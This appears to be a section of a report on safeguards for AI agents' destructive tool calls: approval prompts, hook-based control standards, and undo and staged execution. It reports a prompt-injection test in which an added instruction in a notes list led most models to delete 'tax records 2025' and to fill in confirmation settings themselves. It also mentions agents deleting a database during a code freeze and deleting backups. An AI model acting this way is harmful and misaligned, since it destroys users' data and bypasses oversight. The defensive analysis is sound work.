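Almost every scheme relies on human approval, but much of the software doesn't require it. Yao and colleagues studied the two places where a tool call can pause for approval. The application can show a prompt before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question back through the application. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Of the 41 applications and kits they examined, 32 have no approval step by default.

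Some server developers leave the confirmation of destructive calls to the application, and some application developers leave it to the server. One server skips confirmation because its developer expects applications to control these calls. The researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in the sample, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool would run without enforced approval. The figure falls to 47.5% if the sample also includes seven closed-source applications, so it depends heavily on which products people use.

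The researchers then tested what happens when an agent can act without asking a person for approval. A user told an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list contained an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of the five low-cost models followed it, in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. In some runs, the server required a confirmation setting before it would delete anything. The models often filled in the setting themselves, even when the attacker's text did not mention it. A confirmation that the model can supply therefore does not replace a person's approval. Stronger models may resist such simple attacks better, but they can still misread a request.

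Yao and colleagues calculate that the unapproved share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool without a hint marking it as safe. The 25 applications would also interrupt users more often, prompting for 82.6% of the tools that looked destructive but weren't, up from 32.5%.

More prompts could make each one less effective. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Maccherone cited. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, people refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using these figures to promote auto mode as an alternative, but the decline within sessions is what you would expect from fatigue.

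The same data suggests that people can pay attention when what they're asked to approve is worth reading. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections may have nothing to do with safety, such as when a plan is poorly designed. Still, a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, while a single command often doesn't.

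*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fit both groups). A prompt might show the command that runs a setup script but not what the script will do to the user's files. The study covers only reported cases, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

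Both problems are reasons to follow Microsoft's advice and show the approver the actual tool calls, but the file study suggests showing their effects as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. For the bookkeeping agent, a useful prompt would show the old and new account numbers side by side and include the next invoice's due date, Friday.

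### A standard place to intervene

Each agent product has its own way of pausing or blocking a tool call, so a company that uses several has to write the same rule for each one. The Agent Control Standard is meant to fix this. Version 0.1.0 became public on May 27, 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). Fogel works for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the standard.

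The standard relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's software must call a separate program before it continues. That program, the "Guardian Agent", receives the tool's name, the arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation. It can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the tool call. The standard also has hooks for writing to memory and starting another agent, two less obvious ways an agent changes something.

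In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the standard as a donation. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* now presents it as part of OWASP's AI security project but gives no version number, and there is no sign of a release after 0.1. A copy of the project's code repository, *Agent Control Standard*, labels version 0.1 a public preview. Its roadmap lists version 3 as the release that will support denying and modifying calls within the Model Context Protocol itself. The copy may be out of date, but it suggests that the most useful part for stopping harmful writes will not be available soon for many tools.

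Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, defines eight points at which a policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. It also specifies what happens when a check fails, because a broken check could otherwise let every action through. Microsoft's worked example blocks email to recipients outside the company.

Both documents standardise where a control goes but not what it should prohibit. A hook could block a false bank account number as easily as an outgoing email, but someone must first write a rule about bank account numbers.

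### Undo and staged execution

Research, like the schemes, rarely covers undoing what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count covers correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or deletion. The survey found the last of these even less often.

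Researchers have built several systems that can undo an agent's actions, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each group of actions, and a separate agent records the actions so that it can undo them.

*Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) instead delays the effects of an agent's actions until the system has checked the whole sequence. The system makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. This could help with chains of calls that look harmless one at a time. It also works against leaks, because an email in the outbox hasn't leaked anything yet. The system still needs a way to recognise a bad sequence, and a plausible bank account number might pass the check.

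Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a complete undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A leak fails the third condition, and so does changing the bank details once somebody pays the invoice.

Restoring even a complete backup can erase other people's work. In the paper's small tests on prepared files, an agent edited a file, someone else then made a legitimate change, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased that change. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The problem would be worse in a busy database, where other people may make hundreds of changes before anyone notices the bad one.

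Outside services also limit what can be undone. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services should offer an undo function with each operation and state its conditions. Some could reverse an action only for a limited time, some could reverse the action but not the payment for it, and others could not reverse it at all. An agent or a policy engine could then consider the deadline before acting.

### Whether general security standards already cover this

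Publishers of AI schemes can reply that they don't need to repeat ordinary security advice. NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, already covers backups and configuration changes. Most companies that follow OWASP or ATLAS also follow a general security standard, and a list that repeated that whole standard would be too long to use.

Backups work well for large, obvious deletions, whether the data was deleted by an attacker, an agent or an employee by mistake. Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent deleted. Backups help less with false records. If an agent changes a supplier's account number on the first of the month and the supplier complains on the thirtieth, every backup made since the change contains the false number, and restoring an older one would erase a month of genuine entries. The company needs a log of who changed the field and its previous value.

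Change control normally covers changes to software and system settings, which staff propose, review and test before they go live. Editing a supplier's record is routine work, so it may never go through that process. Replit's code freeze was a form of change control, and it failed, apparently because nothing outside the model enforced it.

General standards also don't cover how to apply older controls to an agent. A nightly backup is sensible when people make the changes, but an agent can alter thousands of records between two backups. The agent's account may also have access to the backups, as in OWASP's example of an agent that deleted them to save money. The AI schemes could address that access with a short instruction to keep backups where the agent cannot change them, without repeating a general standard.
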